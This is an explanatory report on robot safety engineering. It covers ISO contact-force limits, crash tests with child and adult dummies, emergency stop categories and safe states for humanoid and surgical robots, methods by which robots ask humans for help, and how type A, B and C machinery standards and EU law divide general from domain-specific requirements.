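When contact is possible, designers can limit its force instead of enforcing a minimum distance. ISO distinguishes transient contact, where the body part can recoil from the robot, from quasi-static contact, where it is clamped between the robot and something else.

For transient contact, engineers can estimate the highest safe speed by treating the body part as a spring. The energy that goes into compressing the spring is ½μv², where v is the speed at which robot and body part approach each other. The reduced mass μ combines the two masses: 1/μ = 1/m(body part) + 1/m(robot), so it is always smaller than the lighter of the two. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring stores an energy of F²/2k, where F is the force and k the stiffness. Setting the two energies equal gives:

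v = F / √(μk)

The table applies this to a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, the mass the moving arm brings to the point of contact. The inputs are illustrative, and a designer would have to take the real values from the current standard. The adult hand and chest have the same force limit so that the effect of mass and stiffness is visible.

| Body part | Mass | Reduced mass | Stiffness | Force limit | Highest speed |
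|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult's hand, free to recoil | 0.6 kg | 0.57 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Adult's chest, free to recoil | 40 kg | 8 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |
| Adult's hand, held against a table | Cannot move | 10 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 0.32 m/s |
| Small child's chest, adult force limit | 15 kg | 6 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 0.72 m/s |
| Small child's chest, half the force limit | 15 kg | 6 kg | 25 N/mm | 140 N | 0.36 m/s |

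The robot is allowed to hit a free hand at more than twice the speed allowed for a chest, because the hand is light and the robot pushes it away. If the hand rests against a table, it cannot recoil, and the permitted speed falls to about a quarter of the free-hand speed. Even that can be too fast, because the motors may keep pushing after the impact, which is why the standard has separate limits for clamping.

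A factory worker standing upright can usually recoil from a blow to the chest, but a patient lying on an operating table cannot, because the table blocks the movement. The contact therefore changes from transient to quasi-static, even if the robot, its speed and the body part it hits are the same.

The two rows for the child show that a correct equation can give a dangerous speed limit when only some of its parameters are updated. If an engineer enters the child's lower mass and changes nothing else, the permitted speed rises from 0.63 to 0.72 m/s, because a lighter body recoils more easily. But a child can probably tolerate less force than an adult. If the child's limit is half the adult's, the safe speed is 0.36 m/s.

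*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that engineers usually set one constant robot speed for a workplace, based on the possible collision that requires the lowest speed. Which collision that is depends on who can enter, because a bumper that reaches an adult's thigh may be level with a small child's head.

A force limit also depends on the surface being blunt, because the same force on a smaller area produces more pressure. The standard therefore limits both force and pressure. In the Control Design trade article *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, one specialist, Nelson Shea, says that a force-limited robot that handles a knife still needs proper guarding. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard has dropped the term "collaborative robot" because whether people can safely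 work next to a robot depends on the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece.

### Where the pain limits came from

The contact limits for industrial robots aim to keep the pain from an accidental blow within what people find acceptable. The public bibliography for ISO/TS 15066 suggests where these limits came from. It lists a University of Mainz project on people's sensitivity to pain from contact with machines, which ended in 2014, and collision experiments from the same year at Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg. It also lists Japanese work on pain tolerance from the 1990s and a 1988 US report on the body measurements and masses of male military aviators.

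The bibliography does not link each number to its source, so the data on aviators may have been used only for body masses. Still, none of the listed titles concerns children, patients or old people. That choice was sensible for a document about industrial workplaces, and it becomes a problem only when somebody copies the limits into a product for a nursing home.

Pain is a cautious limit on contact force for a healthy adult because it usually begins well before injury, and a person in pain pulls away or shouts. An anaesthetised patient does neither, and someone with nerve damage may not feel the blow. In a person with brittle bones, the force that breaks a bone may be much closer to the force that causes pain. For these people, volunteers' tolerance of a force is weak evidence that it is safe.

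ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the contact limits to change. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has limits for 29 body regions and, according to Hartmann and colleagues, requires installers to measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts. These measurements can confirm that a robot stays below the limit at a given point, but not that the limit suits the person who will stand there.

### Crash tests with adult and child dummies

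Evidence on injury risks to children comes from crash tests like those more common in the car industry. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) reports tests with Qolo, a wheeled device that carries people who cannot walk. Qolo weighs 60 kg empty, about as much as a delivery or cleaning robot, and weighed 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

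At a Swiss car-testing centre, a rail system drove the device, which had a flat nylon front, into one of two standing dummies. One weighed 15 kg and represented a child of three to five, and the other weighed 81.5 kg and represented an average American man. The child dummy took 14 impacts to the head, chest or lower legs. The adult dummy took five, all to the lower legs, where a low robot would hit a standing adult.

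The main speeds were 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. The highest is a closing speed, for example when a person walking at 1.6 m/s meets a robot driving at 1.5 m/s. Sensors in the dummies recorded head acceleration, neck forces, how far the chest was pushed in, and the load on the shin bone. Paez-Granados and Billard converted these readings into probabilities of injury with methods from car safety. One method, the head injury criterion, combines the strength and duration of the acceleration into a score.

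| Result | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head injury score (133 kg device) | 10 | 44 | 549, a 14% risk of serious injury |
| Risk of serious injury to the child's chest | Not significant | Not significant | 51% (133 kg device), 32% (60 kg device) |
| Risk of a fractured shin in the adult | 7.7% | 14.9% | 33.2% |

Paez-Granados and Billard treated a 5 per cent risk of serious injury as acceptable, as the car industry does. By this measure, the direct blow to the child was acceptable at 1.5 m/s but far over the limit at 3.1 m/s. The adult's risk of a broken shin exceeded 5 per cent even at the lowest speed, but the injury scale they used rates that fracture as moderate.

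According to the spring model, raising the robot's mass from 60 to 133 kg should hardly change the force on a 15 kg child, because the reduced mass rises only from 12 to 13.5 kg. As predicted, the measured peak forces on the chest were almost the same, at 1.26 and 1.27 kilonewtons. However, the heavier device pushed the chest in further, by 27.6 instead of 23.4 millimetres, and the estimated risk was much higher. Under a limit on peak force alone, the two collisions would count as equally dangerous. With so few repeats, part of the difference may be due to chance.

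Many of the worst injuries in the tests came from hitting the ground. When a dummy fell after the impact, its head hit the concrete hard enough to probably cause serious injury in 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy and 1 of 3 with the adult, and slowing the robot did not reliably help. Contact limits for the chest or hand do not cover this harm because they apply only where the robot touches the body. A factory worker will probably stay upright after a slow push, but a toddler or frail patient may not. The tests cannot show how often a collision would make a person fall, because a dummy does not try to keep its balance.

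Paez-Granados and Billard also fitted a computer model to the head impacts to cover other speeds and materials. The model predicts that the risk of a skull fracture in children aged 3 to 12 reaches 5 per cent at a closing speed of 1.41 m/s. A rubber cover reduces the peak acceleration by up to 82 per cent. This fits the spring equation, in which lower stiffness permits a higher speed. The model also predicts concussion in small children at only 0.15 m/s. If this is right, almost no mobile robot could safely touch a small child's head. However, the lowest speed in the physical tests was 1.0 m/s, and Paez-Granados and Billard advise caution with the simulated results.

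The child figures also have a weakness: data on injured children are scarce, so the researchers scaled adult data to a child's body to get the probabilities. They had only one dummy of each kind and could not get a suitable female one. They cite estimates that the risk of shin fracture is 1.68 times higher in women under 40 than in men of the same age, and also higher in people over 70.

These results can't simply replace the industrial limits, which are based on pain, because a collision may hurt a great deal without causing what the car industry defines as a serious injury. With the illustrative chest values from the earlier table, a 60 kg robot would reach the adult force limit if it hit the child at about 0.5 m/s. The crash tests found no significant risk of serious chest injury at three times that speed. A pain limit makes sense for a worker whom a robot may bump every day, and a limit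 based on serious injury makes sense for a rare accident in the street. A robot that spends all day among small children probably needs the stricter pain limit, with values measured for children.

Paez-Granados and Billard recommend keeping closing speeds below 1.5 m/s near vulnerable people, or using absorbent covers. If a pedestrian walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the closing speed is already at the limit even when the robot is standing still. The robot's permitted speed therefore depends on how fast the people around it move, as the separation distance does.

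### When contact is the task

In all these cases, contact is an accident that designers try to avoid or soften. A rehabilitation robot, however, has to push on its user to work. *Validating Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration* describes two such devices, Achilles for the ankle and Wristalyzer for the wrist. Clinicians use them on people with neurological conditions to find out how much of a stiff joint's resistance comes from the tissue and how much from reflexes. Each device either holds the joint still against the patient's effort or turns it within limits that staff set beforehand.

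The safety test for these devices used ropes, weights and a force sensor in place of a patient. The testers checked whether the robot applied the torque, or turning force, that staff had set, and whether it kept the torque below the maximum. Achilles passed both checks and stopped before reaching the maximum.

An industrial contact limit has only an upper bound, and less force is always better. With Achilles, too little torque is also a failure, because it leads to a wrong measurement and perhaps the wrong treatment. The upper bound also has to suit the particular joint, since an ankle that has recently healed from a fracture will tolerate less torque than a healthy one, whatever limit a general table gives.

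Pain thresholds don't apply in surgery, because the patient is under anaesthetic. The rule "limit the force" still applies, but it means, as it did for Robodoc's bone cutter, that the robot should apply no more force than the planned effect needs, and only to the tissue in the plan. The maximum force depends on the procedure and the patient, so a limit for bone would be far too high for the nerve beside it.

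The usual separation rule can work for a robot that cuts when the blade's target and the person to protect are in different places. Surgery is an exception because the patient is both the target and the person to protect. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* describes a robot that cuts meat while a person places pieces on the table in front of it. The designers confine the arm to a region above the cutting board, limit its speed and torque, and require a way to stop it immediately.

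As with factory workers, a surgical robot's arm should not hit the nurses and surgeons around the operating table, and limits based on healthy adults at work suit them reasonably well. The robot may therefore need an ordinary contact limit for the staff and a procedure-specific one for the patient, and its control system has to detect which of them the arm is touching.

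## Are stopping and handing over to a person safe everywhere?

When a robot can't tell what it is touching or what to do next, engineers usually have it either stop or ask a person. Neither rule works everywhere. Stopping helps only if the robot is safe once it has stopped, and asking helps only if somebody can give the right answer in time.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In category 0, the machine cuts the power to its motors immediately. In category 1, it slows to a stop under control, then cuts the power. In category 2, it stops the same way but keeps the power on. Emergency stops generally have to use category 0 or 1, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots.

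Stop categories matter even for an ordinary arm. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, while in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault, category 1 for the emergency stop, and category 2 for routine protective stops.

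Cutting the power works for a fixed factory arm because its base is bolted down and its brakes close when the current stops. A broken cable therefore has the same effect as pressing the emergency button. Engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault stops the machine from working but leaves it in a safe state.

A fail-operational design keeps enough of the machine working after a fault to avoid harm. The machine must be able to reach a safe state, but it doesn't have to finish the job. This usually requires duplicate parts, and the duplicates must not fail for the same reason. For example, if two computers share a battery, both stop when it dies.

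### An arm that pins a person

Stopping can prolong an injury even in a factory. Suppose a robot arm presses a worker's hand against a table, and a colleague hits the emergency stop, which locks the brakes with the hand still trapped. If the hand has a stiffness of 75 N/mm and the arm has compressed it by 5 mm, the arm keeps pressing with 375 N until somebody moves the arm.

The safe state here is an arm that no longer presses on the hand. The robot can back away by itself if its motors, joint sensors and control system still work and the control system can detect which direction is free. Otherwise, someone has to release the brakes by hand. The release must work without power, and the person must know how to use it, because releasing the wrong joint may let the arm drop onto the victim. A factory will probably have such a person within earshot, but someone who lives alone with a household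 robot may not.

### An instrument inside tissue

The biopsy team in Long Beach could cut the power to their robot because the surgeon held the tools. If the robot holds them, a sudden stop may do harm. Breathing can shift the liver by more than a centimetre, so an instrument held rigidly may tear the tissue around it. If the arm goes limp, its weight may push the instrument deeper.

The safe state also depends on the stage of the operation. A cutter should stop turning, and the current to a tissue-sealing instrument should switch off. But jaws that clamp a bleeding vessel have to stay closed, because opening them would restart the bleeding. The surgeon must then be able to take over or remove the instrument and continue by hand. This requires an arm that supports its own weight, jaws that keep their grip, a working camera and a manual release. An emergency button that has the same effect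 on every motor can't meet all these requirements.

### A car in a live traffic lane

A car that stops on a motorway because its software is uncertain may cause the crash that the stop was meant to prevent. Developers of automated driving therefore aim for the car to reach a minimal risk condition when the trip cannot continue. This is a stable state in which the remaining risk is acceptably low. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that pulls over to the roadside.

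A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes gently at 2 m/s² needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. During that time its brakes, steering and power supply have to keep working, along with enough sensing and computing to check the neighbouring lane. If too much has failed, stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on may be the best the car can do.

The level of automation determines who is responsible for bringing a vehicle to a minimal risk condition. In the widely used classification by the engineering body SAE, a Level 3 system may ask the driver to take over, whereas a Level 4 system must reach that condition without help.

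Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. The manoeuvre would have made sense after a minor collision with another vehicle, but not with a person under the taxi.

### A robot that falls without power

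*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid robot at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. A fixed arm is conventionally made safe by cutting its power and braking its joints, but a humanoid locked in the same way will probably fall over and could trap a toddler or an old person underneath.

The safe state for such a robot is to stand balanced on both feet with its power on. Its motors, battery, balance sensors and balancing software have to keep working, so some of the robot's most complicated software has to work correctly when something else has gone wrong.

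*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a factory's safety system still works for a humanoid. The Siemens researchers put a small humanoid in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. When someone enters through the open side, a light curtain detects them and a safety controller sends a stop command by radio. The robot then stands still until an operator resets the system.

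Established methods can give failure rates for everything up to the controller's stop command. In a Siemens reference system for a conventional emergency stop, the controller and its input and output modules have about five dangerous failures per billion hours. A pair of switches then cuts power to the motors, which a walking robot must avoid. The humanoid's response to the stop command has no comparable failure rate, and its onboard computer has no safety rating. Ding and colleagues conclude that industrial methods for safe distances and contact transfer only "up to the point of demanding a stop".

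They tentatively compare the humanoid's stop to category 1. Category 2 seems to fit better, because the robot needs power to stay standing. An emergency stop in category 2 is normally not allowed, but according to *Physical AI*, the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1 makes an exception if keeping the power on prevents additional hazards and the system monitors the standstill. A humanoid might qualify, but somebody would have to show that the monitoring is reliable.

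A walking robot also can't stop safely at every moment. Halfway through a step, it may have to put its foot down first. Sun and colleagues measure this with a probability:

V(x) = P(the robot reaches a stable stance within a time limit, without a fall or forbidden collision, if it starts to stop in state x)

The state x includes the robot's posture and speed. The researchers simulate stops from many states, record which ones succeed, and train a neural network to estimate V. They run extra simulations near the boundary between success and failure, where the estimate is least certain. If V drops below a chosen threshold, the robot stops automatically before a safe stop becomes impossible. Raising the threshold prevents more falls but interrupts the work more often.

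The monitor was tested on a real humanoid, but only for a known task and environment. Its estimate also depends on the program that carries out the stop, so engineers can't reuse the estimate unchanged for another robot or job.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a second option for when a stop is unlikely to succeed, which is to damp the robot's joints and soften the fall. In simulation, stops succeeded from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states outside the training data and failed from about 6,500. This failure rate is per attempted stop, so it can't be compared directly with the safety controller's failures per hour. Prather and Keller think success rates describe balance better than hourly failure rates, because a robot may fall without any component breaking.

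To protect bystanders, Prather and Keller suggest, for example, that a humanoid near a person should stand so that it would fall away from that person. They also describe a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height. For an average humanoid, the zone would be about 3.3 metres across, which is wider than most corridors. If people stand on every side, the robot has no safe direction to fall.

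The habit of pressing the emergency button at the slightest doubt may not transfer either. On a Rainbow Robotics legged robot, the button makes the joints resist movement and disables control, so the robot may sink to the floor. The company's *Emergency stop procedures* tells users to press it immediately in a real emergency but not for everyday stopping, because repeated use can add risk.

### A standard based on balance

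ISO is preparing a safety standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels, and any number of arms.

Earlier robot standards mostly group machines by where people use them. Prather and Keller note that the requirements were written for particular applications and risks. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the proposal for the new standard, describes the gap this leaves for mobile industrial robots that balance actively. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, doesn't cover the risks of moving around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply in industry.

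Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told a conference that the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is. The committee therefore chose to group robots that may fall when they lose power, whatever their shape, ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026. This is a better basis for a general rule than whether a robot counts as a humanoid, because a fall depends on physics.

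ISO still limits the new standard to industrial workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and leaves out household, medical and surgical robots. A separate ISO draft covers other industrial mobile robots and excludes those that balance actively. Within industry, the committee has therefore divided mobile robots by whether they balance actively, which is a physical property. But a humanoid that moves from a factory to a home leaves the standard's scope even though it falls in the same way.

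This limit is partly reasonable. The new standard can require a controlled stop everywhere, but the consequences of a failed stop depend on who is nearby. Prather and Keller suggest that robots in public may need a higher standard of stability than those that only occasionally encounter trained staff.

ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it by February 2026. Franklin said then that they aimed to publish around May 2028, 36 months after approval, which she described as fast for a standard. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

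By June 2026, the project had reached stage 30.20, in which national committees comment on a first full draft. The draft still needs a wider vote and final approval. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a trade-magazine guide, reported on 21 September that the standard had not been published and had no announced date. Part 1 covers the robots themselves, and ISO plans a second part on how companies install and use them.

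### How a robot can decide when to ask

The second rule requires a robot to recognise when it is unsure. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for robots whose plans come from a language model. The model suggests several actions and gives each a probability. These probabilities may be too high or too low, so the researchers calibrate them with conformal prediction, a statistical technique.

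They collect n example situations with known correct answers. For each one, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct answer, so a high score means the model did badly. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from low to high, and take the score q in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one action is left, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person.

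Suppose there are 19 examples and the acceptable error rate is 10 per cent. The researchers take the 18th score, say 0.8, so the robot keeps actions with a probability of at least 0.2. Someone then asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and it sees a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.1, it picks the plastic bowl without asking.

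The method guarantees that in at least 90 per cent of new situations, on average, the actions the robot keeps include the correct one. This holds only if the new situations come from the same distribution as the examples. If engineers calibrate a robot on kitchen tasks, the guarantee doesn't cover a hospital ward, where the robot could ask for help too rarely without any sign that something is wrong. All errors also count equally under the guarantee, so picking the wrong medicine counts the same as picking the wrong bowl.

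More recent work has not solved these problems. Sinha and colleagues list calibration in unfamiliar situations among the main open challenges, and note that it is hard to define what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. They also want robots to separate uncertainty that affects the task from uncertainty that doesn't, and to choose between asking, withdrawing and exploring further. A robot that relies on uncertainty alone to detect danger will probably miss some dangers, because its model may be confident and wrong.

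Too many questions from a robot can overwhelm the people who answer them and cause delays, so asking more often is not always safer. *Physical AI* describes a method that accounts for this with a supervision budget. The robot asks when a situation is unusually new or risky compared with what it has seen, and the budget determines the threshold. The person hands back control once the robot's proposed action agrees with theirs and the estimated risk falls below a second threshold. A drawback is that a robot with fewer supervisors will ask less often, even if its work is just as dangerous.

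### Who answers, and how quickly

A robot that asks for help relies on someone who is paying attention, understands the problem and has time to respond. The table shows how much these conditions can vary in typical situations.

| Person | Attention | Competence | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon at a console | On the operation throughout | Expert on the patient, less so on faults inside the robot | Often seconds, for example during bleeding |
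| Factory operator | On other work nearby | Trained on the machine and its cell | Minutes, if the arm has stopped safely |
| Remote supervisor of many robots | Divided, with some robots unobserved | Trained, but limited to what the sensors show | Seconds for a moving vehicle, minutes for a parked one |
| Frail person at home | May be asleep or in another room | Knows their own wishes, but probably not the robot | Hours for tidying up, seconds when the robot is supporting them |

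In surgery, the surgeon is already watching, so a robot that asks a question can get a quick answer, but the question can also distract the surgeon from the patient at a critical moment. In a factory, the operator may take a while to arrive, but the delay usually only reduces production.

How quickly a remote supervisor responds depends on how many other robots need help. If a fleet sends 20 requests an hour at random times and each takes two minutes on average to handle, the supervisor is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of four minutes before the supervisor looks at a request. At 27 requests an hour, the wait rises to 18 minutes. Adding a few robots to a fleet can therefore make each robot much less safe, even if nothing in the robots changes.

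A frail person at home can best answer questions about their own preferences, such as whether they want help getting up. The robot should ask a technician or carer whether its damaged joint can still carry the person's weight. The person is poorly placed to judge this and may agree too readily, because a humanlike appearance leads people to overestimate a robot's intelligence, as Prather and Keller warn. The robot may also have to call for help if the person does not respond.

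Restarting after a stop raises the same issue. In Ding and colleagues' cell, an operator must clear the area and confirm the reset. This works because the operator can see the whole cell and knows what to check. Pressing a similar reset button at home might only show that the user wants the robot to continue. *Physical AI* also distinguishes removing the immediate danger from restoring the conditions needed to finish the task. A robot in a safe state may still be unable to continue.

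### The wider rules behind both heuristics

The general rule behind "when in doubt, stop" is to bring the robot to the least dangerous condition it can still reach, and to make sure the parts it needs to do this still work after the fault. To apply the rule, engineers have to know what happens when the power goes off, whether the robot is touching or carrying anyone, what is moving towards it, and how long the final condition will stay safe.

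The general rule behind "when unsure, ask a person" is that whoever can decide best in the time available should decide, and the robot should keep people safe until the answer arrives. Applying this rule requires knowing who is on duty, what they can see and how long they usually take to respond. Engineers also need calibration examples from the place where the robot will work. If the answer may take longer than the situation allows, the robot needs a safe way to wait, so asking often depends on being able to stop.

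A hospital robot that has lifted a patient halfway out of bed needs rules for both stopping and handing over to a person. If it detects a fault, holding still under power may be safe for a minute but not for an hour. Lowering the patient back onto the bed is probably better, as long as the bed is still underneath and the robot has enough power and working force sensors. A nurse in the room can check the bed at once, but at night the robot may have to decide before anyone arrives.

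## How do safety standards divide general from domain-specific requirements?

Engineers who write machinery standards have long had to separate rules that apply to every machine from rules for one kind of machine. They sort their standards into three types, A, B and C, from most general to most specific.

### Three types of standard

A type A standard gives concepts and a method for all machines. ISO 12100, on risk assessment and risk reduction, is the main example. A type B standard covers one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard that many machines share. For example, ISO 13855 covers where to place a light curtain, and ISO 13851 covers how to design a control that needs both hands. A type C standard covers one class of machine. *Validating Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration* lists ISO 10218 for industrial robots, ISO 13482 for personal care robots and ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks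 as type C.

If a type C standard, which covers one kind of machine, conflicts with a more general standard, the type C standard prevails for machines that comply with it. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, ISO's *Robotics* standard for industrial robot arms, states this rule. The reason is probably that a committee for one kind of machine knows facts that a committee writing a general rule could not consider. For example, most machines can safely follow a general rule that an emergency stop cuts the power, but the committee behind ISO 25785-1 has to deal with robots that fall over without power.

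The rule also has a drawback when a machine is moved to another domain. A requirement in a type C standard may replace a more cautious general one because only trained adults will be present. Outside the factory that reason no longer applies, but the machine may still be built to the less cautious requirement.

The rule also does not settle the conflict between ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, and ISO 3691-4 over contact forces for an arm on a mobile platform. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 covers such an arm but not the hazards of driving it around. The designer has to return to a risk assessment of the whole machine.

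*Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar hierarchy for medical devices. ISO 14971 covers risk management, IEC 60601-1 covers medical electrical equipment in general, and many other standards adapt IEC 60601-1 to particular devices. IEC 80601-2-78, the standard for rehabilitation robots, can modify, replace or delete requirements of the general standard.

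Even a type A standard such as ISO 12100 is general only within machinery. Its methods have much in common with those of ISO 14971, which covers medical devices, but a medical manufacturer also weighs the remaining risk against the benefit to the patient.

### One hazard at three levels

Suppose a factory arm puts parts on a metal table and could crush a worker's hand against it. At the type A level, where nothing is specific to robots, the designer describes the machine, the task and the people, identifies the hazard and estimates the risk. The designer then reduces the risk in a fixed order of preference: design changes, such as a weaker motor or more space above the table, then guards and sensors, then training and protective equipment.

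Type B standards cover individual safety measures. ISO 13854 gives the minimum gaps that keep body parts from being crushed, and ISO 13855 gives the distance needed between a light curtain and the hazard. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 cover how reliably the control system must stop the machine. These standards apply to a metal press as much as to a robot, but some of their values depend on the size of people's bodies and how fast they approach.

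At the type C level, ISO 10218-1 requires limits on the arm's movement, protective stops, and measurement of the arm's stopping time and distance. It also covers moving the arm without drive power, which rescuers may need to do to free a trapped hand. ISO 10218-2 adds the contact limits.

If a similar arm holds an ultrasound probe against a patient's abdomen, the patient's hand could get caught between the arm and the bed rail. The designer can ask the same questions as before. A wide enough gap at the rail still prevents crushing, but the designer has to check it against the patient's body. The type C contact limits no longer apply, because they are for working adults.

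Training is also of little use for the patient, who may be confused or asleep. The order of preference in machinery design therefore seems to be a rough guide to transfer. A gap too wide to crush a hand protects people whether or not they have been trained. There are exceptions, such as a weak motor, which is an excellent safety measure on a packing line but can't lift a patient.

### The same process, different ratings

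Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly when needed. IEC 61508 is the general standard for it, and several industries have their own versions, including IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Machine builders can also use ISO 13849, which has a separate rating scale.

A3's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety* argues that the safety process carries over between cars and machines. In both industries, engineers identify hazards, assess risks, set safety requirements, design to meet them, test the result and keep records that link each step. The article says a company that does this well in one industry should keep most of the benefit when it moves to the other, but it gives no data, and its writers are consultants who sell help with such moves. Still, Bessler and colleagues describe much the same workflow for collaborative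 robots, and Ding and colleagues were able to reuse it for a humanoid up to the point where the robot has to stop.

The ratings are harder to transfer. A rating expresses how dependable a safety function has to be. IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use safety integrity levels (SIL), ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL), and ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL). For the two machinery scales, the permitted rates of dangerous failure are:

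| Dangerous failures per billion hours | SIL | PL |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | None | a |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | 1 | b |
| 1,000 to 3,000 | 1 | c |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2 | d |
| 10 to 100 | 3 | e |

Even within machinery, SIL 1 corresponds to two performance levels, and PL a has no corresponding SIL. ASIL D, the highest automotive level, has a target of fewer than 10 failures per billion hours, a rate that would more than satisfy SIL 3. But the failure rate covers only random hardware faults, and each standard has its own requirements for duplicate parts, self-tests and software development. The consultants conclude that any conversion needs a structured technical analysis.

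The ratings also depend on assumptions about people. To find the required PL, a designer asks how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they can avoid the harm. If the injury is serious and exposure is frequent, the designer needs PL d when people can avoid the harm and PL e when they can't. ISO 13849 is not the standard for medical robots, but by its logic the same arm would need a safety function that fails about a tenth as often around a sedated patient as around a trained operator.

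Car engineers ask whether the driver or another road user could control the situation. For a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation, ISO 26262 assigns ASIL B if almost every driver could cope and ASIL D if a substantial share could not. If a company reuses a part rated ASIL B for this reason in a warehouse robot, the rating still depends on a driver's intervention, but the robot has no driver.

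Operating hours differ too. If a car part is designed for 10,000 hours of driving, a warehouse robot that runs day and night will use up those hours in about 14 months. After that, a failure rate measured on younger parts may no longer be correct.

The consultants argue, for example, that a distance sensor for a machine that moves at up to 2 m/s wouldn't suit one that reaches 67 m/s (241 km/h). With a response time of half a second and braking at 2 m/s², the slow machine stops within 2 metres. The fast one needs about 480 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 5 m/s², so its sensor has to detect obstacles hundreds of metres further away.

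However, the example shows a problem with speed more than with domains. The sensor would be equally unsuitable for a very fast machine in the same factory, and it might be adequate for a car that only drives slowly around a car park. An engineer needs to know the range, speed and surroundings for which the sensor was tested, and the name of the standard on its certificate is only a clue to these.

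A sensor can also endanger someone without any fault, for instance if its software wasn't trained to recognise a person under a blanket. Integrity ratings don't measure this risk. The car industry has a separate standard for such limitations, ISO 21448, and the consultants advise machine builders to analyse them more before deploying machines in public places.

### What ISO 10218 excludes

ISO (2011) restricted ISO 10218-1 to industrial robots but added that its safety principles "can be utilized" for non-industrial robots. A note listed surgery and healthcare among the non-industrial uses. A surgical engineer could therefore use the principles but could not claim to comply with the standard. The sentence permitting this use did not specify which parts of the standard were principles and which were details of industrial practice.

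The introduction and scope of the 2025 edition no longer contain this sentence. Instead, ISO lists medical robots and healthcare robots as separate exclusions, along with consumer products and robots that lift or transport people. At least two of these exclusions apply to a robot that lifts patients. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) has similar exclusions.

The foreword to part 1 doesn't list the sentence's deletion among the main changes, so the reason for it is unclear. Engineers may still borrow a method from a standard that doesn't cover their product, but they can no longer cite the sentence as encouragement. OSHA's *Robotics* page still has the old wording.

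The new edition states its assumptions more explicitly. It defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the public has restricted access or is not expected, and it assumes that the people allowed in are working adults. The definition includes laboratories, warehouses and pharmaceutical sites. An arm that sorts blood samples in a closed hospital laboratory therefore seems to fall within the scope, but the same arm would fall outside the scope if staff used it to take the samples from patients. The boundary depends on who is near the robot and what the robot does to them, and these facts are more useful than the type of building for judging whether a rule transfers.

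### Which EU law applies

In the European Union, industrial robots fall mainly under machinery law and surgical robots under medical device law. *Validating Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration* explains that the Machinery Directive of 2006 treats an arm sold on its own as partly completed machinery. The company that builds the arm into a cell for a particular job counts as the manufacturer of the complete machine and must show that the machine is safe. The Machinery Regulation will replace the Directive on 20 January 2027.

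Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer has to define what the device is for and provide clinical evidence for that use, so nobody can certify a general-purpose arm as a surgical robot in advance. Bessler and colleagues point out that a medical device that is also a machine has to meet the essential safety requirements for machinery as well. The hazards of a moving arm remain in a hospital, and the law adds medical requirements to the mechanical ones.

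The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, used to treat the two kinds of robot more alike. An annex to the Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, while only a few of its provisions apply to those covered by Section B. In July 2026 the EU moved machinery from Section A to Section B, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July.

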